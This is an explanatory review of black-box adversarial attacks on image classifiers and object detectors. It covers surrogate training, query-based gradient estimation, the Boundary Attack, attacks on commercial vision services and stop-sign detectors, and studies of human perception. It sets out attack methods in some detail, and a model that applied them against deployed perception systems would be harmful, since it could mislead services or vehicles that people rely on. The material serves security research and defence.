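# Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on AI Perception: How Outsiders Fool Systems They Cannot See Inside

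## How an AI system can be fooled by someone who cannot see inside it

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make an AI system err. The input may be an image file, a printed sign or a patterned jacket, and the error may be a wrong label, a missed object or a report of an object that isn't there. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, traces early cases to 2004, when researchers fooled the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks, but it required full access to the model. Companies that run image-recognition services or sell cars with cameras rarely give strangers that access, so in practice an attacker usually has to work without it.

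### From pixels to a decision

A digital image reaches a model as a grid of numbers, one or three per pixel. A classifier, which assigns a single label to the whole image, passes the grid through layers of arithmetic that reduce it to a much shorter list of numbers. The model also has a list of weights for each label. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get that label's score. ResNet-18, a small and widely used classifier, computes scores for 1,000 labels from just 512 numbers (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). The model usually converts the scores into confidences that sum to one, then picks the label with the highest. This last step doesn't check whether the image resembles anything in the training data, so every image gets a label.

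A detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and labels the object. It scores many candidate boxes and discards those whose confidence falls below a set threshold. One-stage detectors such as YOLO are usually faster than two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, but usually less accurate (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*).

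To make a stop sign disappear (a hiding attack), an attacker only has to push its score below the threshold, not make it look like something else. But the score has to drop in every candidate box that covers the sign, at every size, which is why Vassilev and colleagues rate detectors as harder to evade than classifiers. An appearing attack raises the score of an empty box above the threshold.

### Why tiny changes add up

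An adversarial example is an input that someone makes or alters to cause an AI system to misjudge it. In the usual formal version, the attacker starts with an image x that the model labels correctly and adds a change δ, called a perturbation, that alters no pixel by more than a small amount ε. The attack succeeds if the model's label changes but a person would still give the original one. An attack is called targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

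*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued, with a few lines of arithmetic, that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Researchers had earlier attributed this vulnerability to the networks being highly nonlinear.

A linear model might score an image by multiplying the brightness of each of its 10,000 pixels, a number between 0 and 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. A positive total means "stop sign", and one photograph of a stop sign scores 0.4. Darkening every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightening every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01 changes each pixel by two or three of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0, to −0.6.

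In general, the shift is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. It therefore grows as images get larger, even though the limit on the change to each pixel stays the same.

The effect depends on the direction of the changes. If the same 10,000 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.01, a hundredth of the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same thing in real networks. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples of handwritten digits. Networks trained with random noise of the same size did about as badly, at 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

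So the toy attack is a list of 10,000 plus and minus signs, and attackers differ in how they get the list.

### What an outsider gets to see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model and can compute the signs of its gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's parameters, code or training data. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box, such as when the attacker knows a model's design but not its parameters. They class all of these as evasion attacks because they target a model already in use, whereas poisoning attacks tamper with training. The term "black-box" covers attackers in very different positions, four of which are described below.

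**The target returns scores.** The attacker sends an input, called a query, and gets confidences back. In the toy model, brightening one pixel moves the score up or down by 0.0001, which reveals one sign. Ten thousand queries would recover the whole list. NIST calls this a score-based attack.

**When the target returns only labels**, changing a single pixel has no visible effect unless the score is already close to zero. The attacker therefore has to work along the boundary between two labels, where small changes do flip the answer. This is called a decision-based attack, and it can do better than attacks that use more information. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and then built the strongest one yet for services that return scores for just the top few labels. It still did worse than existing attacks that use the label alone. Extra information helps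 only once someone has worked out how to use it, and researchers had put far more effort into the label-only case. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, whether the target returns scores or only labels.

**Only the target's outward behavior is visible.** NIST's two terms don't cover this case, but many deployed systems return no output to the public. An outsider sees only whether a car brakes, for example, or whether a post climbs a trending list. An attacker can still experiment, but each trial is slow, and the result depends on other software as well as the model. A car that fails to brake may have missed the sign, detected it too late, or lost track of it.

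**The attacker knows only what the target is for.** In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) called this setting "no-box" because the attacker cannot query the target or see its training data, and has only a handful of similar images. They trained small models on at most 20 images from two classes. An ordinary classifier memorizes so few images, so they trained a network to redraw every image as one fixed sample image of its class, which it can only do by learning what separates the two classes. Adversarial examples made on such networks, using ten face images for each example, cut the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service from 100% to 15.40%. The face experiments, however, allowed each pixel to change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, ten times as much as in the toy model.

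### Why an attack on one model works on another

Li and colleagues prepared their images without using the service. They relied on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. The attacker builds or downloads a surrogate model, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the result to the real target. It is not obvious why this works, because two networks with different designs and training data have entirely different parameters.

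Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer between models because networks that learn the same task all end up resembling the same linear classifier, so a direction that hurts one hurts the others. If so, models should agree on which wrong answer to give, and a less linear model should agree less often. They made adversarial examples on a deep network and showed them to a plain linear classifier and to an RBF network, which responds only near points it has learned. Where both models in a pair were wrong, the linear classifier gave the deep network's wrong answer 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. Attacks made on a more linear surrogate should also transfer better. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested this by removing nonlinear steps from the later layers of the surrogate, found that transfer improved,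 and called the hypothesis "partially verified".

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that correlate with the label, and a small perturbation can reverse them. Training rewards a model for using anything predictive, so it uses these "non-robust features" as well as ears and tails. Any other model trained on similar pictures will learn many of the same patterns, so the same perturbation will fool it too.

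In one experiment, researchers took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, perturbed each image until a classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, and then assigned it that label. To a person, the new collection simply looks mislabeled, with dogs marked "cat", for example. A new model trained on this collection and tested on normal, correctly labeled photographs scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random. It still scored 43.7% when each class always got the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. The model can only have learned to beat guessing from the perturbations.

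If this account is right, attacks on the original classifier should transfer more often to designs that learn more from the mislabeled set. Ilyas and colleagues found this pattern across five designs.

If linearity is the cause, changing the type of model should affect robustness even when the data stays the same. If fragile features are the cause, cleaning the data should affect robustness even when the type of model stays the same. Ilyas and colleagues showed that it does, since ordinary training on images stripped of those features produced considerably more robust models. Both predictions have some support, and both accounts could be true. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that they measured usefulness only in supervised classification, and argues that a truly useful feature should also help under other ways of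 training.

Stevinson and colleagues propose a newer explanation for transfer, based on how networks represent concepts. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap, and a change to one concept also affects others. In small artificial networks where they could control the overlap, transfer between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' internal arrangements became more alike. They present this explanation as a complement to the older ones.

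All three imply that attacks transfer better when the surrogate resembles the target, and recent measurements support this. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between closely related models, such as smaller and larger versions of the same design. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depends heavily on the pairing of surrogate and target, and that shared pretraining is a strong factor. When a vendor offers a low transfer rate as proof of robustness, it may therefore mean only that the tester picked a poor surrogate. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks also give attackers no guarantee of success.

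### Files, objects and merely unfamiliar inputs

Everything so far assumed that the attacker can set pixel values directly. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, call this a digital attack because it alters the image after the camera has formed it. A physical attack alters the object, or the light on its way into the lens. It has to work across changes in distance, angle and lighting, and a camera won't record a shift of two brightness steps on a distant sign, so physical perturbations are usually visible. Many take the form of a patch, a confined pattern that changes the model's output, and rely on passers-by taking them for ordinary stickers or shirt designs.

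An input can also fool a model without a computed perturbation if it is out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples the model was trained on. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits. It assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above one half, and its average confidence in those mistakes was 92.8%.

Fixing one of these weaknesses can leave the other in place. The same researchers trained a network until it made no errors on random noise, but it failed again when they moved the noise one small step in a calculated direction.

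Crude attacks seem common outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimization. Attackers using these methods need no surrogate model or queries, only a guess about what the training data left out.

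### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended error, so it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. When both of Goodfellow's models were wrong, the linear classifier gave the same answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time. Across all the deep network's mistakes, the rate was 54.6%.

A physical attack can fool a detector in most video frames and still never make the car run a stop sign. Wang and colleagues printed altered stop signs from earlier research, stood them at the roadside, and filmed them along a car's path from 45 meters away to 4. They then fed the detection rates into a driving simulator. The most effective attack, against an older version of YOLO, succeeded in 71.2% of frames, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 miles per hour.

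Part of the reason is that the 71.2% works out to be an average miss rate over nine distance bands, including those beyond 20 meters, where this detector didn't find an ordinary stop sign either. The same calculation gives a miss rate of about 66% for an unaltered sign. Between 10 and 15 meters, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

Timing explains the rest. A car's software tracks objects from frame to frame, so a few correct detections are enough to register a sign if they come before the car has to brake. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 meters to brake. In another of the attacks, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames when the car was 15 to 20 meters away, so the car was already tracking the sign by the time it had to brake.

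The car is still not safe, because when Wang and colleagues later redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter for braking, the rate of stop-line violations rose by around 70%. Tests like this, which run the whole driving system and let it react, were still rare when *AD²* (2026) reviewed the field. Most studies had attacked one component at a time.

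## Image-recognition services attacked through their public interface

Several companies sell image recognition over the internet. A customer's program sends a picture to the service's public interface (its API), and the service returns labels, often with a confidence score for each. An attacker can open an account like anyone else and see the model's output directly, rather than inferring it from whether a car brakes. They can keep sending pictures for as long as they can pay. Between 2016 and 2018, three research groups attacked commercial services this way, each with a different method.

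### Training a copy on the target's own answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the target model's output labels and has no large set of labeled images. Such an attacker can't train a surrogate model in the usual way, so the researchers labeled the surrogate's training images by querying the target model.

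The attacker starts with a handful of images, for example ten of each digit, sends them to the target and trains a rough surrogate on the answers. They then use the surrogate to make new images. For each image x they compute

x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F/∂x)

where F is the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave to x. The derivative shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower that score, and λ is a small step size. The attacker sends the new images to the target, adds the answers to the training set and trains again. Every round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400.

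The formula moves each image in the direction that changes the surrogate's answer fastest. The target's labels are most informative there because they help show where its boundary runs. When the researchers used random noise to choose the images instead, their surrogates failed to learn. Once the surrogate is ready, the attacker runs a white-box attack on it and relies on the resulting images transferring to the target.

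Papernot and colleagues first attacked MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained a network on whatever data a customer uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits and 36 hours later had a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, which they could query but not inspect. Starting from 150 other digits in the same collection, they trained a surrogate that reached only 81.20% accuracy. MetaMind's model still misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made using the surrogate. To check that this didn't depend on having images from the same collection, they repeated the attack starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. The new surrogate was only 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it.

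An attacker's copy of a model, called a surrogate, can be inaccurate and still be good enough for an attack. On a traffic-sign classifier that the researchers trained themselves, a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with over 71% accuracy.

For Amazon and Google, the researchers also tried logistic regression as the surrogate, a simple linear classifier much like the toy model in the first section. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Amazon's documentation indicated that its service also used logistic regression, which helps explain its higher rate. A refined version of the method used 2,000 queries and raised Google's rate to 97.72%. The attacker makes these queries only once, to train the surrogate. The researchers tested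 each surrogate with 10,000 adversarial examples, so 800 queries come to less than a tenth of a query per example.

These results are narrower than the company names suggest. All three models were in the researchers' own accounts and were trained only to read small grayscale digits. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, thirty times as much as in the toy model. A person can still read a digit changed that much, but can see that something is wrong with it. Photographs have proved much harder, and Suya and colleagues write that this kind of surrogate training fails on complex image classification.

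### Estimating the gradient from pairs of queries

An attacker who wants to fool a photo service can download ready-made surrogates instead of training one, but targeted attacks transfer poorly. In an earlier attack on Clarifai, another image-recognition company, only 18% of the targeted examples worked. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cite that figure and do without a surrogate altogether. (Andrew Ilyas also led the work on non-robust features in the first section.)

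Their method estimates the gradient, the list of numbers that shows how strongly each pixel affects a score:

g = (1/(2nσ)) Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, n

Here x is the current image as a list of numbers, and f(x) is the confidence the target returns for the label the attacker wants. Each uᵢ is a random pattern the same length as x, with every entry drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The small number σ sets how strongly the attacker applies each pattern, n is the number of patterns, and g is the resulting estimate.

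The attacker adds a faint random pattern to the image and queries the score, then subtracts the same pattern from the original image and queries again. The difference between the two scores, divided by 2σ, is the slope of the score along that pattern. The attacker multiplies each pattern by its slope, which gives more weight to patterns that change the score more and reverses those that lower it. When the results are averaged over many patterns, the parts that raise the score add up and most of the rest cancels. Testing n patterns takes 2n queries. Comparing only one side with the unaltered image would take almost half as many, but the two-sided difference cancels some of the error from curvature.

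Measuring every pixel separately would take far more queries. For a color image of 299 by 299 pixels, one gradient would take 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries, and the attacker needs a new gradient after every step.

In the 10,000-pixel toy model, an estimate from 50 random patterns takes 100 queries and would get only about 53% of the signs right, compared with 50% for guessing. This slight advantage adds up across the pixels, so changing each one by 0.01 according to the estimated signs would shift the score by about 0.056, almost always in the right direction. That is more than five times the typical effect of random signs. In a real network, the slopes change as the image changes, so many rough estimates that take few queries each are more useful than one exact estimate that soon goes out of date.

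After each estimate, the attacker moves every pixel a small step in the direction given by the estimate's sign, trims any change that exceeds the limit ε, and repeats. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on a research classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They picked a random wrong label for each of 1,000 images and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.05. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

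This version needs a score for the chosen label, but a service that returns only its top few labels won't give a score for "dog" if the picture shows skiers. For such services, the researchers started with a photograph of a dog and gradually changed it to look like the picture of skiers, using gradient estimates to keep "dog" among the returned labels. With only the top label and its score available, this took over four times as many queries.

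When the target returned no scores, the attackers estimated a substitute score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the target still returned the wanted label. An image well inside the "dog" region keeps that label more often than one near its edge. Because each substitute score required many queries, the median query count rose to 2.7 million.

One Clarifai service at the time charged at least $2.40 per thousand images after the first 2,500. At that price, a single adversarial image would cost about $22 if it took 11,550 queries and about $6,500 if it took 2.7 million. Sending many near-identical queries may also attract attention, although attackers can spread them over several accounts.

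The commercial target was Google Cloud Vision, a different product from the one Papernot and colleagues had used. Google had trained it on its own data and sold it ready to use. Google published no full list of its labels, and its scores didn't behave like probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues started with a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looks like the skiers but that the service labeled "dog" with a score of 91%. No pixel differed from the skiing photograph by more than a tenth of the brightness range. The service still labeled the setting correctly, with "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%.

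This was a demonstration on one image, with no reported success rate or query count. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the attack took about 170 gradient estimates, or 20,000 queries. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, then showed that an attacker with access to scores may not need to estimate a gradient. Their program picks a random direction from a fixed set, tries adding it to the image and subtracting it, and keeps the change if the score moves toward the attacker's goal. The program has fewer than 20 lines of code, and they demonstrated it on Google Cloud Vision too.

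### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

At about the same time as the Google Cloud Vision attack, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, a simpler way to work from labels alone. Most earlier attacks start from a correctly labeled image and change it until the label changes. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and gradually makes it look more like the original.

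Suppose the original shows a cat and the attacker wants the label "dalmatian". They begin with a photograph of a dalmatian, though random noise is enough if any wrong label will do. In each round, the attacker takes a random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the cat photograph, then a small step toward the cat. If the target still returns "dalmatian", the attacker keeps the new image. Otherwise they discard it and try another random step. The image ends up following the boundary between the two labels while getting closer to the cat.

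The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at close range, so a short random step along it should land on either side about equally often. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, the steps are too long for the local curvature and the program shortens them. The search ends when even tiny steps toward the original image fail.

In the published example, about 10,000 queries produced a picture that people clearly see as a cat, with no trace of the dog, but that the network still called a dalmatian. Getting as close as possible to the original took an average of 1.2 million queries on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed only about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. The label-only attack's final perturbations were still nearly as small, with a median squared change of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ against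 DeepFool's 7.5 × 10⁻⁸.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, which recognized over 500 brands and over 10,000 celebrities, respectively. Clarifai returned scores, but the researchers gave their program only the names. They show five successful examples for each model, where the service reported a different name or none. Clarifai's models were harder to fool than the research classifiers. A few examples needed equally small changes, but most needed changes at least a hundred times larger per pixel, which left slightly visible noise in some pictures.

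The two papers therefore published eleven pictures as evidence of attacks on ready-made services, one on Google's and ten on Clarifai's. These examples prove that the attacks can work on such services, but not how often they do.

### How many queries an attack needs now

Much of the recent work assumes that the attacker sees only labels. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives the usual reason, that cloud vision services and biometric recognizers often reveal nothing else. The table compares one of the newest attacks, from *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), with the attacks from 2018. All figures are for targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, though not the same classifier.

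| Attack | What the target returns | Largest change per pixel | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | 0.05 | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | 0.05 | Median 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label | 0.05 | Median 2.7 million | 90% |
| Yuan and colleagues, one example photo | Top label | 0.2 | At most 5,000 | 40.2% |
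| Yuan and colleagues, thirty example photos | Top label | 0.2 | At most 5,000 | 77.4% |

GuidedRay uses only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount, up or down. As in the toy model, the attacker looks for a list of plus and minus signs, in this case one that changes the label with the smallest possible change per pixel. The hard part is finding any list that produces the chosen label. When Yuan and colleagues took the signs from the difference between the original and an unrelated photograph, they reached the chosen ImageNet label in 0.5% of trials. When they used a photograph of the chosen class instead, they reached it in 10.1%.

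The attack therefore rotates, crops and recolors its example photographs to generate many different lists, and tests each with one query. When a list works, the attack flips blocks of its signs and keeps every flip that allows a smaller change. More example photographs give more varied lists, which is why thirty do so much better than one.

The 500-fold drop from 2.7 million queries to 5,000 overstates the improvement, because the newer attack is allowed to change each pixel four times as much. Its limit of 0.2 is 51 brightness steps out of 256, enough for people to see. With a limit of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of small photographs in ten classes within 5,000 queries, but on 30.4% when there were a hundred classes. Against a ten-class model that had been trained on adversarial examples, it succeeded on 5.7%. The best rival attack did worse in all three tests, at 69.5%, 26.1% and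 1.3%.

In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) fix the number of queries and measure how small the change to the image becomes. They search with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and then redraws it. The attack alters the list, redraws the image from both the old and new lists, and adds only the difference between the two to the original photograph. The result avoids most of the blur that redrawing causes. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, the average change after 1,000 queries works out at about 5 brightness steps per pixel, compared with 15 for the best competing attack. After 10,000 queries, it is under 2, compared with 3. Targeted attacks still leave a change of about 8 steps after 10,000 queries.

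These results suggest that NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries is plausible for an attacker who will accept any wrong label, or who doesn't mind a visible change. An attacker who wants a particular label, sees no scores and has to keep the change small still needs many more. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, in a setting where attacks with access to all scores almost always succeeded.

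Attacks need the fewest queries when they drop the limit on pixel changes. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) uses a language model to suggest ordinary edits to a photograph, such as different weather, a new background or another material. An image editor makes the edits, and the attack uses the target's scores to choose which suggestions to develop further. With a cap of 100 queries, the attack fooled eight ImageNet classifiers on 77.9% to 97.7% of images, and successful attacks took an average of 6 to 14 queries. The targets were research models, and the language model that suggested the edits also judged whether the main object was still intact. Even so, an attacker with a modern image editor could make this many queries by hand.

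### Attacks on detectors

Researchers have also adapted query attacks to object detectors. A detector's public output gives an attacker more information, since it includes the position of each box as well as a label.

*Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) presents BlackCAtt, an attack that first finds the pixels an object detector relies on. It masks different parts of the image and checks whether the detector still finds the object, until it has a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the detection with everything else masked. In 62.45% of cases, some of those pixels lay outside the object's bounding box. A detector may partly recognize a cat from its surroundings, so an attacker can sometimes make the cat's box disappear without altering the cat itself.

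The attack then adds noise to these pixels. It tries those outside the box, those inside it and all of them together, and searches for the smallest change that works. Using only boxes and labels, it removed around 30% of detections by YOLOv11, a recent one-stage detector, while keeping the visible change to each image within a limit. It also created false detections in about half of the images. Noise spread over the whole image had almost no effect, and noise around the edge of the box removed about 10% of detections.

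BlackCAtt compares less well when the attacker also sees scores. Sparse-RS, an existing attack, removed 76.9% of detections with an average of 432 queries, changing at most 0.5% of the pixels. Under the same limit, BlackCAtt removed 58.2% with 133 queries, but it first needs about 2,125 queries per image to find the pixels that matter. Navaratnarajah and colleagues point out that an attacker does this search only once per image and can then try all three goals: removing a detection, changing its label and adding a false one. By their averages, trying all three still takes about 2,500 queries with BlackCAtt, compared with about 1,470 with Sparse-RS. BlackCAtt's advantage is that its changes are much harder to see.

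Both attacks removed or added detections far more easily than they relabeled them, changing the label in only about 5% of cases. This fits the role of the confidence threshold described in the first section.

### What the attacker is supposed to know

It is hard to compare all these figures because each paper gives its attacker different resources. Suya and colleagues sorted their 164 attacks by four questions:

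- Can the attacker query the target?
- Does the target return a label, the top few scores or all of them?
- How closely does the attacker's own data resemble the target's training data?
- Is there enough of that data to train a decent model?

The type of response that best matches real services is the one researchers have studied least. Suya and colleagues think most commercial services return scores for the top few labels, as Google Cloud Vision did in 2018 and Clarifai does for up to 200 classes. Papers on label-only attacks, by contrast, commonly say that these services hide their scores. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for services that return just the top scores, by Ilyas and colleagues. They found none for an attacker who has plenty of images that only partly resemble the target's training data, although anyone can collect such images from the internet. Most transfer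 attacks instead assume data from the same source as the target's, so their measured success rates may overstate how well they work against a service whose training data is private.

Unequal resources also distort comparisons between attacks. One paper reported that its attack, which used four surrogates, needed an average of 1,242 queries, while an older method called Square Attack, which used none, needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues first tried a transfer attack using the same four surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images that attack failed to fool, which reduced the average to 117 queries.

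The newer papers don't always compare their methods with rivals on equal terms. Yuan and colleagues gave four of their five rivals the same example photograph and tested an adapted version of the fifth separately, but they report no rival result with thirty photographs to compare with their own 77.4%. Khine and colleagues say that their method shrinks the perturbation sixfold in targeted attacks on ResNet-50. That matches their result on ImageNet after 10,000 queries when compared with one recent attack, but the reduction is only about 1.7-fold compared with HopSkipJump, an older attack in the same table. Their method also sometimes adjusts its starting point by gradient descent on a classification loss, which an attacker who sees only labels would need a surrogate model to do.

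An attack that makes few queries can also need a lot of computing time. In tests by Song and colleagues, a rival attack called MCGAttack fooled ResNet-50 with an average of about 4 queries, fewer than their own attack needed. But MCGAttack first took more than 19 hours to train, and then over 17 minutes per image, compared with 26 seconds for theirs.

Suya and colleagues found a similar problem in how researchers compare transfer attacks, usually after a fixed number of rounds of computation. One attack that succeeded less than 20% of the time under the usual limit reached nearly 80% when allowed to run longer, and still finished before a slower attack had completed its 40 rounds. They recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off and comparing the total time or cost. They also want more tests with targeted attacks and hardened models, because almost every attack succeeds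 on easy tasks, so the results are of little use in predicting which would work on a difficult target.

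## Image changes that people do not notice

Most of the attacks described so far keep every pixel change within a numerical limit. The limit is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change, which is harder to measure. Researchers often don't test this on people. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 attacks that use physical objects. The inventors of 20 of these attacks had described them as natural or stealthy, but they had run no experiment to support that description for 11 of the 20 and had tested it on people for only five.

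### Two measures of size

The limit ε in the first section caps the largest change to any pixel. That largest change is the L∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th number in the image. The other common measure is the total squared change, Σ δᵢ², or its square root, the L2 norm.

Two attacks can have the same total squared change but very different largest changes to a single pixel. If an attacker changes all 10,000 pixels of the toy image by 0.01, the largest change is 0.01 and the total squared change is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white, the total squared change is still 1, but the largest change is also 1, a hundred times greater than before. Neither measure is enough to determine whether a viewer would notice the faint texture or the white speck.

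The L2 score is an even poorer measure of what people notice when color is involved. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman compared two small dots on a white background. A red dot stands out while a light gray one may go unseen, yet the red dot can have the lower L2 score.

A white pixel has red, green and blue values of 1. Lowering all three by 0.2 gives a light gray, with a squared change of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. Lowering only green and blue by 0.2 gives a pale red, with a squared change of 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. The red dot is therefore the smaller change when measured by squared change, but the two are equal when measured by largest change, which is 0.2 for both. Morgulis and colleagues write that red alters only one channel. On white it alters two, but their point still holds. The comparison does depend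 on the shades, since a vivid red scores far higher than a faint gray.

Speed-limit signs are mostly black and white, so any new color looks out of place. Morgulis and colleagues therefore limited their perturbations to shades of gray, which they thought could pass for wear or sun damage. When they chose signs to print for a road test, they also judged visibility by eye, because the norms had proved a poor guide to it. They didn't check whether other viewers agreed.

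Both measures also ignore where a change falls in the image. A small change can look larger in a dark area, for example, and the eye sees little fine detail away from the center of its gaze.

### What people spot when they are looking

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice image changes of different sizes. They recruited 330 people online and showed each person ten bird photographs in five versions: unaltered, and with pixels changed by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255. Participants had to say whether each image was altered. They almost always missed the smallest changes, caught most of those at 4 steps, and caught over 80% at 8 steps.

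Neural networks fail well before that point. On the same collection of bird photographs, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 was 73.72% accurate on unaltered images but 0.15% accurate when an attacker with full access to the network could change each pixel by a single step.

Outsiders' changes are harder to hide. The 2018 query attack on ImageNet photographs allowed changes of up to 0.05, or about 13 steps, and the skiing picture that Google's service labeled "dog" allowed about 25. Both limits exceed the 8 steps that most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed. However, the photographs were different, and the participants had seen examples of altered images and knew to look for more, so someone scrolling past a picture would presumably miss more.

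Some attacks drop the pixel limit and recolor or redraw parts of the image, on the theory that a person won't question a wall of a different color. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these attacks. Three change colors, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible only if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. This test is stricter than failing to find a difference, which can happen just because a study is too small.

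Viewers rated the images from all six attacks well below the real photographs shown in the same sessions, which averaged 0.59. AdvPP had the highest average of the six, −0.52, and fooled the target model on only 8.1% of images. NCF fooled the model on 92.2%, but viewers rated its images at −1.69, often because of garish recoloring. The target model was trained to resist small perturbations, so the attacks may have had to make larger changes than an ordinary model would require.

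Many papers use automated quality scores in place of human viewers, but these scores ranked the attacks in almost the reverse order of the human ratings. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight such scores, NCF ranked best and AdvPP second to last. Even the most promising single score, which compares each altered image with its original, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the human ratings.

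### Whether the changes sway people too

An image change might mislead people even if they do not notice it. If adversarial examples transfer between networks with different designs, they might also transfer to the human visual system. Two groups of experiments have tested whether they do.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) built perturbations that fooled ten networks at once. They gave the networks an added layer that blurs the image away from the center, as the eye does. The images fooled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time.

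The researchers then showed the images to 38 people. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut off further visual processing. Viewers classified each image by pressing one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers kept the exposure short to limit the brain's use of feedback, which the tested networks don't have. The perturbation changed pixels by 32 steps, enough to see on the screen.

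Any visible mess might make people less accurate, so the experiment had two safeguards:

- In some trials, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept its size and texture but almost eliminated its effect on networks.
- In others, neither answer was right. Viewers might see an airplane altered toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog".

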